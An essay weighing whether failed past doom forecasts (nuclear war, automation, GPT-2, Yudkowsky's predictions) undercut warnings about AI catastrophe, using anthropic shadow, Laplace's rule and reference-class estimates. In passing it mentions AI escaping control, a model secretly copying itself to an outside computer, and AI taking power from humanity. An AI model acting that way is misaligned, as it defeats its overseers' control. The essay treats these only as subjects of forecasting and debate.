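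The objection works against anyone who defends an expensive policy by citing a one-in-a-billion danger. It has little force against the current warnings about AI, because they don't depend on tiny probabilities or on people who haven't been born. Even Scott Alexander's lower figure is one in five. Pinker thinks such numbers are baseless, and if he is right, the case for a costly precaution is much weaker. But that dispute is about how likely the danger is, not how large the loss would be.

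### The world war that did not happen

Nuclear weapons match AI much more closely in the size of the feared loss, and predictions about them failed repeatedly. Hans Morgenthau based his 1979 prediction on his belief that the international system was "simply too unstable to survive for long." Mueller also cites *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller that said people would soon have to choose between destroying themselves and getting rid of nuclear weapons, but they did neither. The Soviet Union gave up eastern Europe and Germany reunited without a war, so Mueller concludes that the international system was "quite stable."

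The history clearly refutes Morgenthau's certainty, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger was small. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 3 percent since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been about 10 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent, about 93 percent. The absence of nuclear war is good evidence against an annual risk of 3 percent, but it favors 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one. The weapons still exist, so the Palladium essay is premature in counting nuclear war among the apocalypses that never came.

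#### How close it came

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signaling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had lost contact with Moscow. According to an officer aboard, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be traveling on the submarine, helped persuade him not to use it.

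Warning systems also failed. On November 9, 1979, the year of Morgenthau's prediction, screens at the American air defense headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system. Fighter planes took off before officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. Less than a year later, a faulty computer chip produced more false reports of an attack.

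On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Relations between the two countries were terrible that autumn, and another officer might have passed on the warning.

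Fear of nuclear war also changed what governments did. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. American engineers fitted many weapons with locks that needed a code. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and a treaty to stop their spread followed in 1968. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

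#### Mueller's reply

Mueller has argued since the 1980s that people overstated the danger throughout the Cold War. In his view, the leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War, were fairly content with what they had, and would have avoided another world war even if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. He compares starting a nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window, and starting a conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more horrible, but a person who is reasonably happy with life will do neither. He also thinks that arsenals shrink mainly because countries stop seeing each other as enemies, whether or not they sign treaties.

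This reply is strongest against the fear of a deliberate war. It fits the end of the Cold War well, since the largest weapons cuts came after relations improved. It also offers a reasonable explanation of why the false alarms did not lead to war. If neither side expected to gain from a war, officers had good reason to doubt a sudden report of an attack, as Petrov did.

Mueller's argument works less well for accidents. The captain of the B-59 could not ask whether Soviet leaders wanted a war, and he had reason to think one might already have started. Leaders who want peace can also make a terrible decision if they have only ten minutes to respond to a false report. The argument is a reason to think that any one of these incidents was less likely to lead to war, but nobody knows how much less likely.

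Mueller's column also approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." This helps the other side, because if people restrained nuclear weapons by choice, then the fear was at least partly useful, and the peace was partly the result of preventing a disaster. But fear did not always help. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, blames all-or-nothing thinking for some of the most dangerous behavior of the nuclear arms race and warns against repeating it with AI.

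### Why survivors always find a clean record

Every argument that infers future safety from past survival has a deeper problem. No one can look back and find that humanity has died out. This is an example of the survivorship effect, the distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

Imagine 1,000 planets where people face a 1 percent risk of extinction each century, and another 1,000 where the risk is 50 percent. After five centuries, about 951 of the safer planets and 31 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all 982 planets find that no past prediction of extinction came true. Those on the 31 dangerous planets may cite this record as a reason not to worry, even though about half of their planets will lose their inhabitants in the next century.

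In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this idea to natural disasters such as giant volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of possible history that nobody could observe because its events would have left no observers. They argue that people who ignore this shadow will underestimate the danger.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans have only a 10 percent chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like this, 500 have no eruption, and everyone survives. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. Only 50 of the 550 planets that are still inhabited, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 50 percent, 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see. In general, if *P* is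 the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find the disaster in their records is *PQ/(1 − P + PQ)*. As *Q* falls toward zero, so does that share. They conclude that history should give people no confidence about an event that would certainly kill everyone.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any collider could produce, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that even if such a collision could destroy the world, everybody able to discuss the matter would live on a planet that had been lucky. They prefer an estimate based on how late the Earth formed. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before such an event could happen.

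#### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow should not change estimates of a risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a perfectly safe Mars. Both use Earth's volcanic record to estimate how often eruptions happen. An eruption that killed everyone on Earth would have prevented Jack from existing but not Jill, so she has no survivorship effect to correct for. But they have read the same record, and Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

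He explains that the figure of 5.5 answers a different question. If Jack knew that the true chance of an eruption was 50 percent, he should expect the record to show far fewer eruptions than that chance would suggest. But Jack knows only the record and wants to infer the chance from it.

Thomas makes the point with an analogy in which a coin landing heads stands for an eruption and a dog's bark stands for the end of the world. Suppose Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias 110 times and gets 10 heads. His dog has a 90 percent chance of barking each time she sees heads, but she stays silent all day. The silence is surprising, but Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from it, because he has already counted the heads. He should estimate the chance of heads at about one in eleven, and it would be silly to multiply that by 5.5 because the dog didn't bark.

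Among planets that survived, the record tends to show fewer disasters than the true risk would produce, but long survival is itself evidence that the true risk is low. These two effects cancel out. With the numbers in Jacob's example, a planet whose chance of an eruption was one in eleven would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of surviving all 110 periods. If the chance of an eruption was one in two, the chance of survival would be less than one in a billion billion billion. Likewise, 951 of the 982 planets with people on them are the safer kind, so a historian who doesn't know which kind she lives on should be about 97 percent confident that hers is one of them.

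Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how the survivors were selected. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet. That none of them has died of a heart attack is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if the diet was bad. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence. Believers in the anthropic shadow think humanity is like the group of 100-year-olds, because only survivors could ask the question. Thomas replies that people learned from geology and history that life had lasted so long, and that they should use that evidence like any other.

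*Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a planet where the color of the sky is connected with past catastrophes. Once the inhabitants have read the historical record, they learn nothing more about the danger from the color. By contrast, *A Pin and a Balloon* lists nuclear war, and even an alien invasion, among the catastrophes that people may have underestimated because of anthropic shadow. Nuclear war is a doubtful example, because it would probably leave survivors who could record it.

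Thomas has the better argument, although he admits that it depends on disputed views about what people can infer from their own existence. Someone who worries about AI therefore can't dismiss humanity's record of survival just by saying that survivors would always find one. The record is evidence of safety, but only from dangers that people have faced.

The longer people have survived a danger, the stronger the evidence that the danger is small. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Thomas notes that surviving this long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. But people have lived with large nuclear arsenals for less than a century, and they have never lived with an AI that could take control from them. Ćirković and colleagues likewise say that the distant past usually reveals little about dangers that humans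 create. Columnists who cite humanity's long survival are therefore applying good evidence about natural dangers, such as volcanoes, to AI that does not exist yet.

### What survivors can measure

People survive near misses, so they can count them without worrying much about the survivorship effect. Near misses can also show engineers, before any disaster happens, whether safeguards work as designed. Suppose a warning system has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 alarms. If the failures are independent, any particular pair should fail together about once in 10,000 alarms, and all three only once in a million. If the records show a pair failing together once in 200 alarms, the failures are probably connected, and the one-in-a-million figure is wrong.

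Petrov's decision may show that the Soviet system had a sensible human check, or that the outcome depended on who was working that night. A few narrow escapes can't settle which is right, but if officers correctly rejected 200 false alarms in a row, the human check would probably be reliable.

Disasters short of extinction can also help estimate the risk of larger ones. Geologists can count small asteroid craters and estimate how often larger asteroids strike, and astronomers can check the result by looking for the asteroids themselves. This works because small and large impacts have the same cause. Even so, the Banqiao dam failure shows that the largest disaster can be far worse than the others. Small AI accidents would be a good guide to the risk of a large one only if both happened in similar ways.

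All of this depends on people reporting what went wrong. The public did not learn about Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s, and Americans learned about the B-59's nuclear torpedo decades after the Cuban crisis. Anyone who estimated the danger of nuclear war in 1985 from public records would have left out two of the most important cases.

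## Repeated warnings about computers and AI

The record of warnings about computers is harder to interpret than the record of nuclear near misses, which historians can count because armed forces documented them. Some people predicted an event by a date that has since passed without it, and they were wrong. Others gave no date, so a decade without the predicted event does not show whether they were wrong or only early.

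### Electronic brains and automation

When the US Army showed ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to the press in 1946, newspapers called it an "electronic brain." Some scientists disliked the phrase, including the British physicist Douglas Hartree, who had worked with ENIAC. He wrote to The Times that the phrase would make people believe such machines could think for themselves, when they could not.

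In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automatic factories would cause so much unemployment that the Depression of the 1930s would seem "a pleasant joke." He guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to come into full use. Over the next twenty years, average annual unemployment in the United States never exceeded 7 percent, compared with about 25 percent at the worst of the Depression.

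In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution." One of the three revolutions was "cybernation," the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee argued that factories could now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labor, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. "The Triple Revolution" set no deadline, but it described a change that had already begun, so people could soon check whether it was right. Between 1964 and 1969, U.S. employment rose from about 69 million to 78 million, and unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.5 percent. A tax cut and the Vietnam War helped, but they could hardly have created so many jobs if machines were making workers unnecessary.

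Skeptics can fairly count both of these as failed forecasts about jobs, but Wiener also warned about control. In a 1960 article in Science, he discussed a checkers program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote it. Wiener argued that a machine might act too fast for people to stop it, so they had better be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and does only what its instructions imply. Neither man gave a date, and researchers still disagree about much the same question.

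The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, combined the two kinds of claim. In 1965 he wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000, but nobody did. If Good meant 60 percent, he gave a 40 percent chance to what happened. A rival who said 10 percent would have given it a 90 percent chance, and so done better by about two to one. But this tested only Good's timing. Whether people could control such a machine remained an open question, because none existed.

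### The charge of crying wolf

Skeptics now make the more pointed complaint that people in AI keep raising the alarm about their own models and nothing happens. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, sums up the companies' routine as "Scare, hype, release." He traces the routine to OpenAI's handling of a language model called GPT-2.

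OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a version about 8 percent the size of the full model. According to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." Journalists still describe GPT-2 as the model OpenAI declared "too dangerous to release," but that phrase does not appear in the announcement.

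Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages and had outside researchers study them. Readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. But in November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

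The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, and the digital-rights group EFF had reason to complain at the time that OpenAI hinted at dangers without backing them up. But the kinds of harm OpenAI listed were real. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), a column that attacks talk of extinction, lists fraud and political deepfakes among the dangers that need urgent laws. OpenAI also never suggested that GPT-2 could kill anyone, so the episode is not a failed prediction of catastrophe.

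In 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos, then released it about two months later with added safeguards. Marcus points out that three people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, had moved to Anthropic. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* also compares the two cases but finds better evidence of danger in Mythos, because it had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. The release doesn't settle who is right, since Anthropic would eventually sell the model whether it had wanted publicity or time for people to repair the flaws. As with Y2K, the repairs people made in the meantime are more useful evidence.

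Jones (2026) makes the charge more broadly in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. He writes that the industry has called unimaginable risks imminent for years and that "none of that has come to pass." For the imminent risks, he links to a news report about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement, which gave no timeline. He has better examples of failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a person on Mars within ten years. These were boasts rather than warnings, but they are a good reason to distrust technology executives about timing, including when they say that superhuman AI is close.

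#### A search for failed predictions

The writer who looked for people who feared trains would end the world also looked for failed predictions about AI. In early 2025 the writer checked several accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter, but none of the criticisms people sent cited such a prediction either. Geoffrey Hinton was a common target. He had said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043.

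The writer admits that the search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer. Proving that no such prediction exists would require reading everything anyone has said about AI. The strict standard also left out people who exaggerate evidence without predicting anything. One researcher replied that a popular account had made his team's experiment sound like a model escaping into the real world, though another reader thought the summary was fair.

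The closest cases involved limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations. Meta had already released a model above that level. The writer rightly calls the proposal a mistake that helped skeptics, because it treated a model already in use without disaster as a possible threat to humanity. According to another accusation, which the writer could not check, the protest group StopAI once said that any model above 10²³ operations risked sudden extinction and demanded that developers delete all such models.

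StopAI's reported claim is much closer to a failed prediction than The Future Society's proposal. Asking for a test is different from predicting that a model will fail it, just as health inspectors visit restaurants they expect to be clean. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for catastrophic risks. Developers have since passed that level too, which shows that the limit would have covered many harmless models. That is a fair objection to the bill's cost, but its supporters had not said that the first model above the limit would be deadly.

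### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, found clearer mistakes in Eliezer Yudkowsky's old work. By June 2022, Yudkowsky had begun writing as if AI were almost certain to kill everyone. That month, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) concluded that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of other thoughtful researchers. Garfinkel still took the risk seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from AI with unintended goals at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

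Two of his six examples are failed forecasts. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected it to wipe out humanity unless somebody built a superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to create an AI beyond human ability, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to write an AI that could rewrite its own code and quickly transform the world. He thought this would take little computing power. AI companies have instead needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Hanson did not foresee modern AI either, and he praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel calls a clear dead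 end. Garfinkel also faults Yudkowsky for treating early arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, for relying on a theorem about rational choice that later critics thought proved little about AI, and for not acknowledging this record.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would later want to correct something. One critic compared the 1999 forecast to a high-school essay and noted that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person. The 2001 forecast also included the words "only a guess." Another commenter replied that disavowing a bad prediction does not remove it from a person's record. Garfinkel defended using the nanotechnology forecast because, like the current one, it expressed unusual confidence that a new technology would soon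 kill everyone.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. People who never make large claims have cleaner records, but they didn't identify the problem years before most of their colleagues. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but said that whether his probabilities were reliable was a separate question. Their reliability matters in practice. Another commenter calculated that someone who accepts a 99.99 percent chance of extinction by AI should value preventing an extinction-level pandemic at only one ten-thousandth of what they otherwise would, since humanity would almost certainly not survive to benefit. At 50 percent, the work loses only half its value.

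Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky's confidence is not, by itself, a good reason for anyone else to be nearly certain of doom. Garfinkel's evidence doesn't count against Hinton or Evan Hubinger, who did not make Yudkowsky's forecasts and give much lower probabilities of doom.

### The drug that is safe until it kills

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander defends people who warn repeatedly. He imagines a patient who wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and feels fine. He then takes 250 milligrams, and later 500, ignoring a new warning each time, and nothing happens. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

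The doctor was right to give his earlier warnings, even though the doses turned out to be safe. He had said only that each dose might be dangerous. Suppose he thought each new dose had a 2 percent chance of killing the patient, the patient thought the drug was harmless, and an observer thought they were equally likely to be right. After three safe doses, the observer should think the patient has only a 51.5 percent chance of being right. If the doctor had instead said "this dose will kill you" each time, with 90 percent confidence, the observer should now give him about a one in a thousand chance of being right.

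| Chance of disaster the warner gives at each step | Observer's confidence in the warner after 3 safe steps | After 10 safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

The observer starts at 50 percent in every row. Paul Christiano's figure of about 10 percent for the coming year belongs in the second row. If he gave the same figure every year and nothing happened for ten years, people would have substantial reason to doubt him, but not to ignore him. Hubinger's 10 percent covers a whole decade, so ten quiet years would be only weak evidence against it.

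Alexander limits his defense to dangers that grow. He contrasts the doctor with a woman he calls Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. No law of politics makes that more likely with each election, so saying "not yet" doesn't support her warning. But a drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, and he thinks AI becomes more dangerous as it gets more capable. He writes that it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists.

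One of Alexander's readers objected that the drug example assumes the point in dispute. The objection is strong when the feared harm is extinction. Any drug will kill at a high enough dose, and sufficiently capable AI can surely help criminals, but it does not follow that AI will kill everyone at some level of capability. The patient also learns nothing from 500 milligrams that would help him survive 1,000, whereas AI developers can learn from each model. Alexander's example shows that earlier safe models do not discredit a cautious warning, but it does not show that AI would be fatal at any level of capability.

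Another reader asked how many safe doses it should take before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless. A puzzle from the same discussion helps to answer this. Somebody flips a coin and, if it lands tails, hides a ball in one of 100 boxes. Before anyone opens a box, the chance that there is a ball is 50 percent, and the chance that it is in the first box is 0.5 percent. After 50 empty boxes, the chance that there is a ball has fallen to 33 percent, but the chance that it is in the next box has risen to 0.67 percent. After 90 empty boxes, the chances are about 9 percent and 0.9 percent.

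Skeptics are therefore right that every harmless model is some evidence that no model will ever be catastrophic, but the people who worry can also be right that the next model is riskier than the last. The calculation depends on knowing that there are 100 boxes, whereas nobody knows how far AI can improve, or at what point a danger would appear if there is one. People can therefore disagree for a long time about how much the safe models prove.

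### What would count against a cautious warning?

Skeptics complain that someone who always says "this might be the one" can never be proved wrong. One of Alexander's readers compared such warnings to the Bible verse about no one knowing the day or hour of the end. The complaint is partly correct, because a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the warnings, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check whether they were right.

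One answer is to set a final deadline, as in the earlier demand that Paul Ehrlich's successors name a date. The writer who searched for failed predictions accepts a deadline of ten years at most. If no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared by then, the writer says, it will be fair to accuse people who worry about AI of crying wolf. Skeptics can check this in 2035, but that is a long time to wait when the danger may arrive sooner.

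Forecasters could get an answer sooner by putting probabilities on events short of catastrophe. Suppose someone who fears AI lists 20 such events for the next two years, such as a model secretly copying itself to an outside computer, and gives each a 30 percent chance. A skeptic gives each 5 percent. If six of them happen, the record favors the first person by about 650 to 1, provided the events are independent. If only one happens, it favors the skeptic by about 55 to 1. Both would have to publish the whole list in advance so that neither could pick out the successes later.

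Some people already keep records of this kind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks publishes predictions with dates, such as "by 2018" or "no earlier than 2019," and later color-codes each as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. Yudkowsky has been reluctant to publish dated predictions about the arrival of powerful AI, because he fears that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He may be right about himself, but other people can't check intuitions he doesn't publish.

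Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded one disagreement. By early 2022 they had both estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more, and Christiano at 8 percent or less. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The result favors Yudkowsky by about two to one. A single result is weak evidence about his judgment and no direct evidence about extinction, but it belongs in his record as much as the nanotechnology forecast does. Forecasting tournaments collect many more results like this.

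### The skeptics' failed forecasts

The people who doubted that AI would improve quickly have a poor record of their own. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about this.

The economist Bryan Caplan at least bet money on his skepticism. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, and he bet that no AI would earn A's on at least five of six such exams before 2029. About two months later GPT-4 earned an A. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but conceded that "GPT-4 is the wolf."

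Marcus argued in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that larger models would not bring reliable reasoning. The Olympiad results of 2025 were hard to reconcile with the title's claim, and the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in 2026 was even harder. Marcus can reply that developers added new training methods as well as making models larger. That defends part of his technical argument, but the title badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of AI's abilities. Steven Pinker's doubts about language models held up no better.

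People who fear AI have also overestimated it. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and there are too few of them. Neither side has predicted AI's abilities well enough for its record to settle an argument by itself, although the skeptics have made the larger errors since 2022.

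After those errors, a person who felt safe because AI could not reason needs a different argument. The errors do much less damage to skepticism about whether even a capable AI could kill everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would kill every last person. More results in mathematics will not refute him, because his objection is about what a capable machine could do to people who fight back.

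## How the answer depends on which past cases are counted

Neither side has forecast AI's progress well enough to settle the argument, so a skeptic may want to estimate the probability of catastrophe from past fears, which requires deciding which cases to count. A doctor faces the same difficulty when she estimates the chance that a 50-year-old patient will live to 80. Suppose that 60 percent of men his age reach 80, but only 40 percent of smokers do, and 85 percent of people whose parents both lived past 90. The patient belongs to all three groups, and all three base rates are correct. If the doctor counts only people who match him in every respect, she may have no one to compare him with.

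Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a 2007 paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too," Alan Hájek argued that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He thought part of the problem goes away once people accept that probabilities are always conditional. On this view, the patient has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that his parents lived long, and neither is his "real" chance. But Hájek conceded that this leaves open which figure the doctor should use.

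A warning about AI belongs to many classes too. It is a warning about a new technology, like the warnings about electric wires, and a prediction that civilization will end, like Hans Morgenthau's in 1979. When it comes from staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, it is also a complaint by engineers about their own product. The feared event, the arrival of something more capable than people, belongs to other classes that have nothing to do with warnings.

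### What six harmless precedents are worth

The casual version of the base-rate objection rests on six fears, from printing to Y2K, none of which ended in human extinction. Six cases without extinction do not show that the base rate is zero, just as six trips without a crash do not show that a new driver will never have one. Some skeptics nonetheless conclude that the rate is zero and that any estimate for AI should start there.

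The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it will happen in the next case is, by this rule, *(s + 1)/(n + 2)*. With no disasters so far, the chance of one in the next case is *1/(n + 2)*.

Suppose a ball lands at random on a line. Its position stands for the unknown disaster rate, and any later ball that lands to its left counts as a disaster. If six more balls all land to its right, the seven balls divide the line into eight gaps, counting the two ends, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. Only the leftmost gap would mean a disaster, so the chance of disaster is one in eight.

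Six harmless precedents therefore give a risk of 12.5 percent, more than the 10 percent that many skeptics consider alarmist. Twenty give 4.5 percent, and a hundred give about 1 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, a skeptic would need 998 harmless cases. No columnist has listed nearly that many, so a short list of failed fears cannot show that the risk is negligible.

This does not mean that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12.5 percent. The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing except the count, and a skeptic has good reasons to reject its assumptions. Because the first ball may land anywhere on the line, the rule starts by treating every disaster rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It therefore gives a 50 percent chance of disaster before the first case, but nobody in 1450 had reason to think that the printing press was that likely to wipe out humanity.

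A skeptic might instead start at 1 in 1,000, and be as confident in that figure as if she had already seen 998 harmless cases. Six more harmless cases would move her to 1 in 1,006. Her position is coherent, but almost all of her confidence comes from what she believed before she looked at the list. She needs a separate argument for starting so low, such as that people are hard to kill off or that machines will stay under control.

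The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and share a single disaster rate, but it is hard to see why printing and a grain shortage would have the same rate. The count doesn't show what would have happened without precautions, either. Y2K counts as harmless even though programmers repaired the most important systems, so a base rate that includes it partly reflects what happens when people act on a warning.

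The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. Catastrophic risk from AI includes mass death, so a critic who blames the printing press for Europe's religious wars would count one disaster in six cases. Laplace's rule would then give a 2/8, or 25 percent, chance of disaster in the next case.

### Species, asteroids and car recalls

Past technology fears are only one possible reference class. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried several others in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which he calls a "rough, non-academic exercise." He wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. It won one of two second prizes of $37,500 among 135 entries, though the judges did not endorse every claim in the winning papers (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

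Five of his classes give estimates of the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction within 50 years. He measured each class in more than one way, so each gives several estimates.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly arrived, more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
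| Consumer products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm done by AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A skeptic who counts only the known threats gets odds of about 1 in 18,500, while someone who counts only the species class gets about 1 in 15. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class and the next most to known threats, because he found the other classes much less informative. He invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet.

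The species class quantifies a common analogy. People who fear AI often point out that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, who are more intelligent but not stronger. To see how other animals fared, Freitas-Groff began with the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths. After people arrived, about half of those species died out over roughly 36,000 years. Because an advanced AI would probably act much faster than early humans did, he adjusted for speed when he estimated the risk over 50 years.

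But humans are only one intelligent species. There are eight species of great apes, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. Dividing the loss among all eight gives an average of about 6 percent. Dividing it among some 450 species of primates gives 0.1 percent. So a single event, the spread of human beings, yields 50 percent, 6 percent or 0.1 percent, depending on whether AI is more like a human, a typical ape or a typical primate.

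Freitas-Groff cites a related point by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence alone evidently isn't enough for one species to dominate another. The megafauna are also a pessimistic comparison, because large animals that breed slowly are especially easy to wipe out. If he counts all mammals instead, about 16 percent of species may die out within a century. People also design AI and can test it, whereas animals had no part in designing humans.

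Past inventions are the class closest to the columnists' list, and here too the result depends on how he counts. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine causing extinction. He applied a variant of Laplace's rule, *1/(2n + 2)*, which gives more initial weight to very high and very low disaster rates. From the same history, he got 5 percent when he grouped similar inventions into categories, which corresponds to nine categories, and 0.6 percent when he counted each invention separately, which corresponds to 81 inventions.

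He also asked how high the true risk could be before a clean record would be very surprising. If each of nine inventions had a 40 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have about a 1 in 100 chance of surviving all nine. With 81 inventions, the risk that leaves the same chance of survival falls to about 5.5 percent each. By the same method, six harmless precedents cannot rule out a risk of 53 percent each. These figures are upper limits, not likely values.

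The answer also depends on which of two valid averages is used to combine the classes. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest numbers, while a geometric mean, found by multiplying the numbers together and taking a root, gives small ones more influence. Estimates of 10 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent have an ordinary average of 3.4 percent and a geometric mean of 0.1 percent. For the 50-year risk of extinction, Freitas-Groff's weighted average over all the classes is 3.75 percent, and his geometric mean is 0.03 percent, more than a hundred times lower.

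Overall, he concludes that reasonable starting estimates for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimated how much of humanity's present resources AI would control, using governments and corporations as one of the comparisons, and got between 5 and 60 percent. Because people might hand over resources willingly and benefit from it, this second range is not an estimate of permanent loss of control. He thinks the chance of that, or of something equally bad, lies somewhere between the two ranges.

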